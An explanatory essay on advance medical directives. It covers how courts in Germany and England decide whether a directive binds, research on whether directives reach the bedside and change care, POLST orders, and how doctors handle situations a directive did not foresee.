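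The BGH overturned that decision. It held that a directive binds only if it contains a concrete decision about particular medical measures, and that a wish for "no life-sustaining measures" is not concrete enough by itself. The author can make it concrete enough by naming treatments or by describing an illness or situation precisely. "Severe permanent brain damage" was too vague to show that this woman had refused a feeding tube. The court also warned against demanding too much, since nobody can be expected to foresee their own future as a patient. A directive that isn't concrete enough to bind still counts as evidence of what the patient would have wanted.

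Seven months later, in *XII ZB 604/15* (2017), the BGH ruled on an identically worded directive, signed in 1998 by a woman who had been in a waking coma since 2008. Her son wanted to stop the tube feeding, against her husband's wishes. The judges said that the condition about consciousness could be precise enough, especially as she had also requested care aimed at relieving pain, restlessness and fear. An expert then found that she had irreversibly lost consciousness. In *XII ZB 107/18* (2018), the BGH confirmed that her directive was binding, ten years after the tube feeding began.

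Part of the dispute concerned another sentence in her form, "I reject active euthanasia", which a lower court had taken to mean that she wanted the feeding to continue. To resolve the ambiguity, the courts turned to witnesses who remembered her talking about two acquaintances in waking comas and saying that she did not want to be fed artificially. The BGH allowed such evidence only because the written text already partly expressed the same wish.

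Both women had signed the same words, which were binding in the second case because the second woman's condition matched the most precise of the four situations. German model forms encourage this kind of precision. Stadt Bielefeld's *Patientenverfügung*, which follows the federal justice ministry's brochure, describes situations, pairs them with decisions about particular treatments, and marks those decisions as an essential part of the document.

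### One clause and three patients

Many forms contain some version of the sentence "No life-prolonging treatment if I am terminally ill." Suppose three people have signed it.

The first is a man in the last days of pancreatic cancer whose heart stops, so the clause clearly rules out CPR. The clause would be less helpful if he had developed a fever instead, because antibiotics might prolong his life but also make him more comfortable.

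The second is a woman who has had a severe stroke. She is awake but cannot speak or understand speech, and with a feeding tube she might live for years. The clause does not cover her because she is not terminally ill. With little evidence either way, one doctor might infer that she accepted treatment in every situation she left out, and another that she never thought about strokes.

The third case is the woman with pneumonia. The clause does not apply while she has a treatable infection, so she should get the ventilator. But a hurried reader may see the refusal and miss the condition attached to it.

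Even a careful reader can find it hard to tell whether a directive's condition has been met. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a finding that the median prognosis for patients with heart failure on the day before they die is still a 50 percent chance of living six more months. *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke* (Alonso, Dörr and Szabo, 2017) examined 35 directives in Mannheim, 21 of which applied to a "terminal condition" or "dying process". Every patient died in hospital, yet the researchers found it hard to establish whether the patients had met those conditions, because death could not be reliably predicted on admission.

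The clause could be rewritten in each of the three styles:

- General: "If I have no reasonable hope of returning to a life worth living, keep me comfortable and let me die."
- Detailed: "If two doctors expect me to die within six months whatever they do, or if I am permanently unconscious, I refuse CPR, a ventilator and a feeding tube. If I have a sudden illness that I may survive, use a ventilator for up to 14 days and then review."
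- Values: "Living at home and talking with my family matter more to me than living longer. I would accept some weeks in intensive care for a fair chance of both."

| Patient | General | Detailed | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, heart stops | No CPR | No CPR | No CPR, by inference |
| Severe stroke, feeding tube | Depends on who judges what is "worth living" | Silent | Points towards stopping if she is unlikely to talk or go home |
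| Pneumonia | Probably treat, but "reasonable hope" is open to dispute | Ventilator for up to 14 days | Ventilator if the chance of going home is "fair" |

The detailed version works best for pneumonia, but only because its drafter had this patient in mind, and the drafter forgot about strokes. The values version gives the stroke patient's family the right question to ask her doctors, but doesn't specify how certain the answer must be. The general version leaves the hardest judgement in every case to the reader.

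### Whether a form can be both specific and general

Fagerlin and Schneider concluded that better drafting could not solve the problem. They compared living wills with statutes. Legislators have to choose a rule, imagine every circumstance in which it might apply, and find words for those circumstances and no others. Legislators can't manage this either, so courts interpret what they write. Property wills work better because most people have little to leave and few likely heirs, and because lawyers both write and interpret them, using formulas refined over centuries.

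The German evidence supports this view. In Alonso and colleagues' sample, "permanent brain damage" fitted nine of the ten patients whose directives used it, while "permanent unconsciousness" fitted none of 17. Yet the BGH found "severe permanent brain damage" too vague to bind and the loss of any prospect of consciousness precise enough. The only one of the two phrases that described these stroke patients would therefore probably not have bound their doctors.

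Strictly speaking, a form can be both specific and general. A Jehovah's Witness who writes "no blood transfusion in any circumstances" has given a specific instruction that covers every case. It works because the refusal does not depend on the prognosis. Someone filling in a questionnaire could also close all its gaps by adding "treat me in any situation not listed here", though she would then sometimes get treatment she did not want. But a form cannot give the right answer in every case for a person whose wishes depend on how an illness is likely to turn out. That describes most people, judging by how much the Boston outpatients' answers varied between situations.

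A signer can reduce the damage by combining styles, with firm refusals for the few situations she is sure about, a default for emergencies and a statement of values for everything else. But one part can contradict another, as the sentence about euthanasia did. Mirarchi found the same difficulty with a POLST form, which turns a seriously ill patient's wishes into medical orders. The orders were to withhold CPR but allow defibrillation, and 75 percent of 223 emergency physicians would not have used the defibrillator, according to KFF Health News. A combined document therefore needs to state which part prevails, or name someone who can decide.

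Signers who already know what illness they have can more easily write instructions that are both specific and complete, because they have fewer situations to describe. People seldom take advantage of this. Of the 35 stroke patients in Mannheim, 26 already had a chronic disease that could shorten their lives or take away their ability to decide, but only one of them, a man with Parkinson's disease, had added anything about his illness to his form.

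## Getting the document to the bedside, and whether care follows it

People usually write a living will far from the hospital where it will be used. Fagerlin and Schneider cite research showing that lawyers draw up about half of living wills and that 62 percent of patients do not give theirs to their doctor. *Advance Care Planning* notes that some people leave the document in a safe deposit box, in the glovebox of the car or taped to the refrigerator. The woman with pneumonia left hers in a desk drawer.

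### From the drawer to the chart

In a study of 182 hospital patients who had completed a living will before they were admitted, only 26 percent of the charts recorded the directive accurately, and only 16 percent contained the form. In another study that Fagerlin and Schneider report, 35 percent of nursing home patients sent to hospital had their living wills with them. Some directives go unrecorded at admission because patients are too anxious to mention them and clerks are too busy or embarrassed to ask.

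Shapiro, a sociologist, and a social worker spent almost three years observing two intensive care units at a teaching hospital in Illinois (*Advance Directives*, 2012). Of 2,216 patients, 36 percent either had a directive, according to them or a relative, or completed one in hospital. Staff kept urging families to bring the documents in, but only 10 percent of patients ever had one in their chart. Professional knowledge made little difference. Among twenty patients who had worked in law or medicine, five had no directive, eleven had one that never reached the hospital, and four had one on file.

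Some of the missing documents probably never existed. Shapiro cites a study in which 28 percent of surrogates reported a proxy appointment that the patient had not made, and 13 percent reported a living will that the patient had not written. One family in her own study decided, after days of painful discussion, to end life support. A doctor then insisted on seeing the power of attorney, which covered only money. Illinois law did not let the family stop the treatment, so it continued.

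Emergency departments do worse than intensive care units, as one would expect when staff have minutes rather than days. Weber, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Advance directives in the emergency department*, reviewed 22 studies covering more than 33,000 patients, most of them American. Among adults of all ages, 20 to 28 percent said they had put their treatment wishes on record, but staff had the record to hand for 6.8 percent at most. (The review left out documents that only appoint a proxy.)

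The figures for nursing homes vary far more. When residents reached the emergency department, 41 and 50 percent of their existing documents were available in two studies, and 98 percent in a third. Another study found rates of zero for some homes and 94 percent for others. Residents' memories and attitudes can hardly differ that much between homes, so the staff's routine is the likelier explanation. Fagerlin and Schneider thought that only unreasonable expense could fix the delivery of documents. That seems too pessimistic for nursing homes, where the same institution keeps the form and calls the ambulance.

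### Electronic records and registries

For everyone else, the obvious remedy is to store the document where any doctor can look it up, but so far electronic records often contain no directive. In *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status*, most emergency patients at high risk of dying had no proxy, living will or other directive in the hospital's electronic record, although the researchers could not count paper copies that families carried. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Low rates of structured advance care planning documentation in electronic health records*, reported the same problem at a single American centre.

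Hospitals do somewhat better with patients who are plainly near the end of life. Weber and colleagues report that staff could find these patients' documented wishes 42 percent of the time. Russell, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease*, timed how long it took to find a patient's resuscitation wishes in the record. They argue that hospitals should treat quick access to these wishes as a key test of an electronic record system.

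A registry is more widely available than one hospital's records because clinicians elsewhere can search it. New York State, for example, has eMOLST, an electronic version of its medical order form. Research on such systems is still thin, and several of the studies listed in *Systems for electronic documentation and sharing of advance care planning preferences* had between 50 and a few hundred patients. Some hospitals also let patients submit directives through an online portal, so they don't have to bring in the paper. The law may still require witnesses or a notary, and *Using the Electronic Health Record Patient Portal to Collect Advance Directives* describes this obstacle.

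All of these systems are based on the assumption that care will change once the document is in the record. Researchers tested a similar assumption in the early 1990s, with paper charts.

### SUPPORT

SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, enrolled 9,105 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. The researchers observed ordinary care for two years before the Patient Self-Determination Act took effect, then ran a randomised trial in the two years afterwards. One group received ordinary care, and the other also had a nurse who helped patients, families and doctors discuss the prognosis and the patient's preferences. The nurse also encouraged patients to complete and use directives where that made sense.

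The nurse made no measurable difference. Shapiro recounts that communication did not improve, and doctors learned no more about which patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. They wrote DNR orders no more often and no earlier. Patients spent as many days as before in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death, and reported as much pain. Crane, Wittink and Doukas (2005) report in *Respecting End-of-Life Treatment Preferences* that nearly a third of patients did not want CPR, yet 49 percent of those had no DNR order.

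A companion study looked at the directives themselves. Teno, Lynn and colleagues (1997), in *Advance directives for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, found that 21 percent of patients had one before the Act, and about as many had one afterwards. What changed was the paperwork. Before the Act, medical records mentioned only 6 percent of existing directives. Afterwards they mentioned 35 percent, and with the nurse's help 78 percent. But patients with directives fared much like patients without them, as these figures from after the Act show (for patients who did not have the nurse):

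| Outcome | No directive | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Record shows a discussion about resuscitation | 33% | 38% |
| DNR order, among patients who wanted to forgo resuscitation | 54% | 58% |
| Staff attempted resuscitation at death | 17% | 9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the results were similar with the nurse. But the rate of attempted resuscitation in the last row nearly halved, so that row is not good evidence that directives had no effect. A quarter of the patients died during their first hospital stay and a fifth had directives, so only about one in twenty would have counted in that row's figure for patients with directives.

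Putting a directive in a patient's chart evidently does not ensure that the doctors making decisions know about it. By the second week, only one in four doctors was aware of the patient's directive, and only 42 percent of patients with a directive had ever discussed it with their doctor.

Knowing about a directive did not always affect care. A separate analysis by Teno's team, which Fagerlin and Schneider quote, found no sign that doctors simply overrode directives. The documents were vague, and relatives were often absent or overwhelmed. Doctors and families also did not think of using the directive until they saw the patient as "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then they would probably have stopped treatment anyway.

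### The case that directives work

The best-known evidence on the other side is Silveira, Kim and Langa's *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010). It used national survey interviews with relatives of 3,746 Americans who died at 60 or older between 2000 and 2006. About 30 percent had needed medical decisions near the end of life but could no longer make them, and two-thirds of that group had a directive. Among those who had asked for limited care, 83 percent received it. Among those who had asked for comfort care, 97 percent received it.

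Shapiro objected that the relatives were the only source for both what the patient had wanted and what treatment the patient received. Interviewers reached them 13 months after the death, on average, and nobody checked the document or the medical record. Four in five had made the treatment decisions themselves, so the interviewers were in effect asking them whether they had followed the directive. The answer categories were also broad. If a man refused life support only in an irreversible coma, and his family stopped it when he was conscious but badly disabled, both the wish and the treatment would count as "limited care", and so as a match.

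These objections apply strongly to the 83 and 97 percent figures, but less to the study's comparison of patients with and without living wills. *Variables that influence the medical decision regarding Advance Directives* reports that the odds of receiving all possible treatment were about a third as high for patients with a living will (an odds ratio of 0.33). If 20 percent of patients without a living will received everything possible, that ratio would imply about 8 percent of patients with one. Relatives who agreed to stop treatment may be more likely to remember that a living will existed, but only a great deal of misremembering would produce a gap that large.

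### Why the two results differ

Even when most patients receive the care they asked for, their directives may not be the reason. Suppose 100 patients ask for comfort care and 97 receive it. If doctors and families would have chosen comfort care for 90 of those 97 anyway, the directives changed the outcome for seven patients, and if they would have chosen it for all 97, the directives changed nothing. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

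Comparing people with and without living wills helps, but the groups differ in other ways. People who write living wills mostly want less treatment and are more likely to have told their families so, which means their relatives might have refused a ventilator even without the document. Researchers can adjust for age or illness, but hardly for earlier family conversations. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns people to groups by chance.

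SUPPORT, however, randomised whether patients got the nurse, not whether they had a directive, so its comparison of patients with and without directives is as observational as Silveira's. The trial was also a weak test of directives. Only 21 percent of patients had one, and the nurse raised the share of these directives on record by 43 percentage points, which put a directive into the chart of about nine extra patients in every hundred. Judging from the audit of SUPPORT directives, few of those documents would have contained an instruction that fitted the patient's condition. Even if every usable one had been followed, the hospital averages would barely have changed.

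The patients differed too. SUPPORT's were 63 on average and already in a teaching hospital, where treatment tends to be aggressive. Silveira and colleagues surveyed families of older people who had died in any setting, about a decade later. The two results can therefore both be true. SUPPORT is good evidence that a programme of nurses, prognoses and paperwork did not change hospital care, and the Silveira survey is good evidence that families usually remember the care as matching the person's wishes.

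### Watching the directive being used

Shapiro and a colleague sat in on 226 meetings between staff and the families of 40 patients whose charts held a directive with treatment preferences, and judged what effect each directive had. They saw no effect in 45 percent of cases. The directive probably helped to carry out the patient's wishes in 26 percent, and probably failed to in 29 percent.

One woman had appointed her granddaughter as proxy instead of her children. The children wanted to stop life support, and without the document Illinois law would have let them decide. The granddaughter insisted that her grandmother wanted a chance. The woman woke up and made the same choices her granddaughter had been making for her.

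In another case the form did harm. A son had ticked a box asking for aggressive care for his mother, who had dementia, unless she was in an irreversible coma. He mistakenly thought a coma was roughly the state she was now in. The hospital felt bound to keep treating her, although her one request to him had been not to be in pain.

Forty patients in one hospital are too few to estimate these proportions reliably, but a hospital average could hide such a mix of help and harm. Shapiro also found that most signers of the Illinois power of attorney had chosen an option under which the proxy weighs benefits against burdens. More than nine in ten surrogates did so, though almost any decision would have complied with that instruction.

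Firm refusals are a harder test of whether care follows the document. *Advance directives and end-of-life decision-making in the ICU* describes 43 patients who died in intensive care with directives that applied to their condition and refused life-sustaining treatment. In their last 24 hours, 77 percent were on a ventilator and on drugs to maintain their blood pressure, but only 12 percent received CPR in their last 48 hours. The review *Variables that influence the medical decision regarding Advance Directives* includes a comparison with a similar split. Among intensive care patients, 9 percent of those with directives received CPR, against 23 percent of those without, but the shares on dialysis were 42 and 46 percent. Staff can decide against CPR before the heart stops, whereas a ventilator that is already running continues until somebody switches it off. Both sets of figures omit patients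 whose directives kept them out of intensive care, so they make directives look less effective than they are.

### Orders instead of wishes

A living will leaves a doctor to decide whether its conditions have been met and then write the orders that put it into effect. With a POLST form, introduced in Oregon in 1991, a clinician does both beforehand. The clinician discusses the options with a seriously ill patient, or with the person who speaks for them, and both sign the form. An ambulance crew can act at once on an order such as "Do not intubate", whereas someone would first have to interpret a wish such as "I would not want a ventilator if I were dying."

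For that reason the form is unsuitable for most people. *Finding, understanding, and acting on CPR orders* states that the form is voluntary and meant for people with a life-limiting illness or advanced frailty, and that healthy adults are not eligible. *Advance Care Planning* suggests, as a rougher guide, that the patient should be likely to die within 12 months. The woman with pneumonia should not have had one at 62, because an order against CPR would have applied that same afternoon if her heart had stopped while she was gardening. In 2025 the National POLST Collaborative changed the name to "portable medical orders", but each state still approves its own form, under names such as MOLST, POST and MOST.

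POLST orders are associated with less treatment, though staff often depart from them. Lee, Brumback and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment with ICU Admission*, studied 1,818 chronically ill patients who had a POLST and were hospitalized in their last six months of life.

| POLST order | Patients | Admitted to intensive care during last hospital stay |
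|---|---|---|
| Comfort measures only | 401 | 31% |
| Limited additional interventions | 761 | 46% |
| Full treatment | 656 | 62% |

Across the first two groups, 38 percent received intensive care that potentially conflicted with their orders. In the comfort group, 14 percent received a ventilator, blood pressure drugs, dialysis or CPR, as did 20 percent of the limited group.

Conflicts were more common when the crisis had little to do with the illness behind the order. Staff gave potentially conflicting care to 45 percent of patients with comfort-only orders who were admitted with an injury, and to 27 percent of those admitted for other reasons. The figure was 23 percent for patients with cancer and 36 percent for those without. Cancer tends to take a course that the patient and doctor have already discussed, but few people with severe lung disease have told anyone what they would want after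 a car crash.

Lee acknowledged that some patients and families had changed their minds. "But in many cases it represents a failure of the POLST system," he said in the University of Washington's *Signed orders help patients avoid unwanted ICU care*. The form may never have entered the electronic record, and relatives may not mention it, so a POLST can get lost just as a living will can. The study covers only people who were admitted to hospital and leaves out those whose orders let them die at home, so it probably overstates how often the orders fail.

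Later research has found similar results. *Ceiling of Care in Acute Care Settings* summarises a study of 26,128 emergency patients by Vranas and colleagues, in which the odds of admission to intensive care were about a third as high for patients whose POLST limited treatment. *Improving Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST) Documentation* reports that a systematic review of 20 studies with 104,554 patients found moderate-strength evidence that such orders may reduce treatment near the end of life. That evidence is largely observational. People with a POLST also know their illness, have talked to a clinician and are close to the decision in time, and any of these might affect their care more than the signed form does.

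### Multiplying the steps

The studies' figures allow a rough estimate of how often a directive passes every step. The table uses a middling figure and a favourable one for each step.

| Step | Middling | Favourable | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has a directive | 68% | 80% | Silveira and colleagues; Pew's figure for people of 80 and over |
| It is in the chart | 27% | 78% | Shapiro; Teno and colleagues, with the nurse |
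| It applies to the patient's condition | 50% | 89% | Clinicians at the time and later reviewers, in Baumann and colleagues |
| Care is consistent with it | 75% | 83% | A study cited by Fagerlin and Schneider; Silveira and colleagues |
| All four | 7% | 46% | |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 0.68 × 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.75, or about 7 percent. Like the earlier calculation for the five conditions, this assumes that the steps are independent, which they probably are not. If two steps each succeed half the time, both succeed 25 percent of the time if they are independent, but 50 percent of the time if the same people pass both. The true figure is therefore likely to be above 7 percent.

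The share of patients who receive the care they want is much higher than the product, because many get it without the document's help. Not every loss in the table is a failure. The woman with pneumonia, for example, rightly drops out at the third step.

The calculation also makes delivery seem more effective than it has been in practice. Raising the second figure from 27 to 78 percent would lift the mid-range product to about 20 percent. SUPPORT's nurses achieved nearly as large a rise, from 35 to 78 percent, but decisions did not visibly change, partly because doctors do not always read the forms in the chart.

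In the intensive care units Shapiro studied, 10 percent of patients had a directive in the chart. Clearer wording could not have helped doctors treating the other 90 percent, unless a relative remembered what the document said. This limit holds whether or not we assume independence.

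## Deciding whether a directive covers a situation it did not foresee

A doctor who has found the directive and read it must still decide whether it governs the treatment she is about to give. She has four questions to answer:

1. Does the patient lack capacity to make this decision now?
2. Is the document valid? (Did the patient make it properly, and does it still stand?)
3. Has the condition it describes occurred, and is this a treatment it refuses?
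4. Would the patient have meant it to apply in these circumstances?

Answering the questions in order prevents mistakes. If the patient can still decide, the doctor should ask her, whatever her form contains. The ambulance staff who mistook a living will for a DNR order had skipped the question of whether the will's condition for taking effect had been met.

Section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* puts nearly the same questions into law for England and Wales. It covers only refusals, which the Act calls advance decisions, so nobody can use one to demand a treatment. A refusal that meets every test has the same force as if the patient were awake and refusing, and doctors who ignore it can be sued. In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) describes how a hospital fed Brenda Grant by tube for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision. The hospital trust paid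 her family £45,000.

### Capacity and validity

Unconscious patients plainly lack capacity, but others are harder to judge. In September 2021 an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease, known in court as PW, arrived at a Birmingham hospital vomiting blood from a stomach tumour. With a transfusion and treatment she might live another five to ten years, but in 2001 she had signed a refusal of blood "under any and all circumstances". A geriatrician asked whether she would accept blood to save her life, and she said yes, if it was "clean". Half an hour later she refused, answering "In that case, I'll die" when he told her that she would die.

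The geriatrician first noted that, on balance, the patient had capacity to refuse a blood transfusion. He changed his mind because he came to think that her second set of answers was formulaic, while the first had involved some thought. Mr Justice Poole (2021), in *Re PW*, heard the case by telephone overnight and agreed that she lacked capacity. Her written refusal clearly covered transfusions. But under the Act, a refusal stops being valid if the patient has done something "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining her fixed decision, and Poole counted words she spoke after losing capacity. He ruled that the refusal was no longer valid and that she should have the transfusion. How much weight such words deserve is disputed, particularly in dementia.

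PW's form also contained a sentence keeping it in force until she revoked it in writing. Poole held that this sentence was unenforceable, so an author in England cannot use a directive's wording to settle in advance whether it will be valid.

A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, signed and witnessed, and it must state that it applies even if life is at risk. The Act does not require anyone to assess the author's capacity when she signs, which Heywood (2014) considers a serious weakness in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*. He discusses E, a 32-year-old woman with extremely severe anorexia who had taken advice from a solicitor and a mental health advocate, and who refused tube feeding in a document witnessed by her mother and a health professional. The judge still found that she had lacked capacity when she signed, chiefly because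 nobody had formally assessed it. Heywood argues that judges override refusals most often on this ground, and that an assessment at signing would protect patients who had capacity.

Sometimes the problem comes from the form. XB, a man with motor neurone disease who could move only his eyes, made an advance decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. The people helping him used a form from the internet with a "valid until" box, and one of the professionals present filled in a date without discussing it with him. According to Ruck Keene, the case reached court days before that date, when XB was still conscious but apparently unable to communicate a new decision. If the date had been binding, his refusal would have expired in the situation he wrote it for. The judge found that he had never agreed to a time limit.

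A document that fails one of these tests still counts as evidence of what the patient wanted. A man called D gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a much reduced life. No witness had signed it, so it could not bind his doctors. Heywood recounts that after D fell into a permanent vegetative state, the judge gave the letter "very great weight" and allowed the doctors to stop treatment in his best interests.

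### Deciding when the condition has occurred

Most living wills take effect when the patient is terminally ill or has no prospect of recovery. Both conditions depend on predictions that doctors often cannot make with confidence until very late. Because of this trigger problem, a directive may be valid and clearly worded, yet nobody can say on which day it begins to apply.

The doctors and families Teno's team studied turned to a directive only when the patient seemed beyond hope. According to the passages Fagerlin and Schneider quote, doctors had first tried life-sustaining treatment in every case where they later withheld or withdrew it.

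The delay comes partly from reluctance to give up on a patient and partly from the difficulty of predicting death. Heart failure patients typically die quickly, from an unpredictable infection or disturbed heart rhythm, so at least half of them still have an even chance of living another six months on the day before they die. A directive that applied only when a patient was more likely than not to die within six months would not cover those patients even on that day.

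Families and hospitals can also disagree for months about whether the condition has occurred. *Re AB* (Poole, 2025) concerned a 43-year-old man whose heart had stopped in May 2024, leaving him with severe brain damage. He had apparently signed a living will a month earlier, though his family suspected it was forged. It ruled out tube feeding and other life-prolonging treatment if he suffered "bad brain damage" and was unlikely to recover enough to live without full-time care. Nobody showed the document to his doctors for almost four months. The hospital trust then wrongly recorded that he had regained awareness. It told the court that his eventual quality of life could not be predicted until his progress levelled off, which might take two or three years.

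An independent expert, Professor Wade, concluded that AB had never regained awareness. He explained that brain damage from lack of oxygen improves for about three months, and that a patient still unconscious after six months has no realistic prospect of waking. On that evidence the condition had occurred by November 2024, but Poole ruled that it had occurred in June 2025.

The wording helped Poole reach an answer. AB had also written of having "no quality of life", and Wade questioned what that meant. Poole read the document as a whole and decided that doctors only had to ask whether AB was likely to go on needing full-time care, which they can judge. Because AB had written "unlikely to recover", the refusal still applied even if there was a very small chance of recovery. If AB had required certainty, his family could have argued about that chance for years.

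Portugal's official form, reproduced in *Portuguese Advance Directives*, lets signers tick the conditions under which a refusal applies, such as an incurable and terminal disease, or no expected recovery "according to state of art". Because the second condition depends on the state of the art, a new treatment can change whether the refusal applies, even if the signer never revises the form. Doctors must still decide when recovery is no longer expected.

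### Circumstances the author did not anticipate

A refusal may not suit the patient's situation even when she lacks capacity, the document is valid and its condition has occurred. Under section 25(4)(c) of the English Act, a refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the patient did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision if she had anticipated them.

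The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of new medication that radically improves the outlook for a disease and makes treatment much easier to bear. A woman who refused the old treatment because it was harsh and seldom worked would probably have decided differently if she had known about the new one.

A new disease can be a harder case. Suppose a man signed a directive in 2015 refusing a ventilator, then fell seriously ill with COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. If he refused because he could not bear any time on a machine, the new virus would not have changed his decision, and his refusal would stand. If he refused because he pictured a slow decline in which he would never come off the ventilator, the possibility of recovery would have mattered a great deal to him. His doctors would have to know his reason, and a form that lists only treatments would not include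 it.

Almost every illness brings something the patient did not anticipate, so whether a directive applies usually depends on whether the unforeseen event would have changed the patient's mind. In *Re AB*, Poole considered this question although none of the parties had raised it. AB might not have foreseen that doctors would keep him alive for more than a year before anyone ruled on his living will. But Poole was certain that the delay "would only have reinforced his decision", so the refusal still applied. It is still uncertain how broadly judges will apply this test, because the refusals in E's and PW's cases failed on other grounds and, as Poole noted, there are few reported judgments on advance decisions.

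The Act's exception for unforeseen circumstances could be stretched a long way, because anyone who thinks a refusal unwise can find some unforeseen detail and claim that it would have mattered. Ruck Keene warns that treating a patient's later change of feeling as a circumstance she did not anticipate comes "perilously close to replacing [the patient's] autonomy with paternalism". Heywood calls the Act's safeguards "opaque, imprecise, and open-ended", though he found early signs that judges wanted substantial evidence before using them, once they accepted that the patient had capacity when she made the directive.

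Elsewhere, courts have given more weight to the text. In a 2009 New South Wales case that Ruck Keene quotes, Justice McDougall rejected the idea that a refusal fails just because nobody told the patient about the benefits of treatment or the dangers of refusing it. He thought a valid refusal could rest on "no apparent rational grounds". Ruck Keene believes that English law, too, should accept that a poorly informed patient can make an advance decision. In England, however, the patient's family could still argue that the patient had not anticipated some benefit of treatment that would have changed the decision. The German courts that ruled on tube feeding also began with the text and asked whether it described the patient's condition precisely enough to bind.

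A strict approach protects patients who meant exactly what they wrote from relatives and doctors who disagree, while the English test protects patients who did not think of what has happened. Patients in the first group have gone to more trouble to be obeyed, but the second group is probably larger, because most people sign standard forms without much medical advice.

### The letter, the purpose, or more time

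When a directive leaves a gap, doctors can follow its letter, follow its evident purpose, or treat the patient until they know more.

Following a directive's exact wording makes it predictable and leaves doctors and relatives less room to bring in their own values. But the outcome then depends on how well the patient wrote it. XB had refused "non-invasive" ventilation, although his ventilator had been invasive since 2003, so his refusal, read literally, applied to a treatment he was not receiving. The judge upheld it anyway because, as Heywood reads the ruling, the mistake did not undermine XB's true intention.

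A clearly worded refusal can also fail if its purpose no longer applies. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, decided in 2003, before the Act, a Jehovah's Witness had signed a detailed refusal of blood two years earlier. She had since become engaged to a Muslim, and there was evidence that she had given up her faith. If her refusal rested entirely on that faith, the reason for it was gone. Her father asked the court to allow a transfusion, and Mr Justice Munby agreed, holding that any doubt must be resolved in favour of preserving life.

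Heywood accepts that this reading may be justified but is uneasy about the result. The patient's directive was recent and thorough, and she had never withdrawn it. "What more could the patient have done?" he asks. Her father needed only to raise a doubt. The people who give evidence about a patient's purpose are seldom neutral, because they usually love her and may be desperate for her to live.

Treating until more is known is attractive for the same reason the *Cruzan* court gave, that a doctor can stop treatment later but cannot bring back a patient who has died. English law leans this way and lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment while a court considers the refusal. A doctor who treats is liable only if she was satisfied that the refusal was valid and applicable, whereas one who withholds treatment must reasonably believe that it was. Heywood sees this as a bias towards preserving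 life.

How sure a doctor should be that a patient would refuse treatment before withholding it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly withholding treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly giving it, and let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse. Withholding does less expected harm when *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 90 percent. If treatment continues until wrongly giving it is three times as bad as it was at the start, the threshold falls to 75 percent. These weights are invented, and people will disagree about the right ones, but treatment can be reasonable on the first night and unreasonable six months later, even if nobody has learned more about what the patient wanted.

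The rule therefore works only if somebody is trying to find out more. PW's case reached a judge within hours of her doctors discovering the refusal. AB's doctors received his living will in August 2024, but nobody raised his unwanted tube feeding as a concern with the court until the following January. Ruck Keene suggests that doctors' doubts should count as genuine only if the doctors have taken steps to investigate them. Families have reason to insist on this, because in practice treatment continues until the question is settled.

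### Two tattoos

A 2017 case in Miami tested all three approaches on a very short directive. Paramedics brought an unconscious 70-year-old man to Jackson Memorial Hospital with "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed across his chest. He had breathing problems, a high blood alcohol level and no identification. The tattoo included his signature, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Do Not Resuscitate Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, adds that he had chronic lung disease, diabetes and an irregular heartbeat, and that he remained unable to discuss his wishes despite treatment.

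Medical Xpress' *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma* (2017) reports that the doctors first decided not to honour the tattoo, because they did not want to make an irreversible choice. They then consulted Kenneth Goodman, an ethicist, who advised them to take it seriously. Goodman reasoned that the man had gone to some trouble to get the tattoo and had "probably seen it pretty frequently since then", so it might reflect his current wishes better than a form he had signed and forgotten. The man grew worse overnight and died without CPR. WGBH's *When a Tattoo Means Life or Death Literally* (2018) reports that social workers eventually found a form on file with the state health department that matched the tattoo.

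Some doctors thought the first decision was wrong. A letter in *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues, 2018) described the team's plan to go against "such prominently expressed wishes" as "most troubling".

An earlier case is a reason for more caution. In 2012 the doctors Cooper and Aronowitz described a man who had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest but told them he wanted to be resuscitated. He had got the tattoo years before, after losing a bet. He too must have seen it often in the mirror, so doctors who followed Goodman's argument would have reached the wrong answer about him.

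Both tattoos were legible, and on a literal reading neither man should have received CPR. To tell the two cases apart, doctors needed information from outside the text, which came from one man's answer to a question and the other's form on file. In England, without a witness's signature and a statement that it applied even if life was at risk, neither tattoo could have bound a doctor, and each would only have been evidence of the patient's wishes. The Miami doctors' first instinct was therefore defensible, although it would have led them to give their patient treatment he had refused.

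### Treating for a set period

A time-limited trial is a more disciplined way of treating until more is known. The doctors and the family agree to start treatment, set a date to review it, and decide beforehand which signs will count as improvement. This lets them see how the patient responds instead of guessing on the first night whether she will recover. If she has not improved by the review date, they stop treatment or change the plan.

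Teno's patients all had a trial of treatment, in a loose sense, before their doctors withheld or withdrew it. That is evidence that trying treatment first fits how doctors already work, but not that a fixed deadline improves the result. The argument for a deadline is that without one, treatment went on until patients were "actively dying", in the words Fagerlin and Schneider quote, and by then there were few decisions left for their directives to guide.

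The length of a treatment trial has to suit the illness. Judging by Wade's evidence in *Re AB*, a review three months after the injury would have been informative, and one at six months close to decisive. A two-week trial would have ended while recovery was still possible. The two to three years that the hospital trust wanted would have kept AB on a treatment he had refused long after his prognosis was clear.

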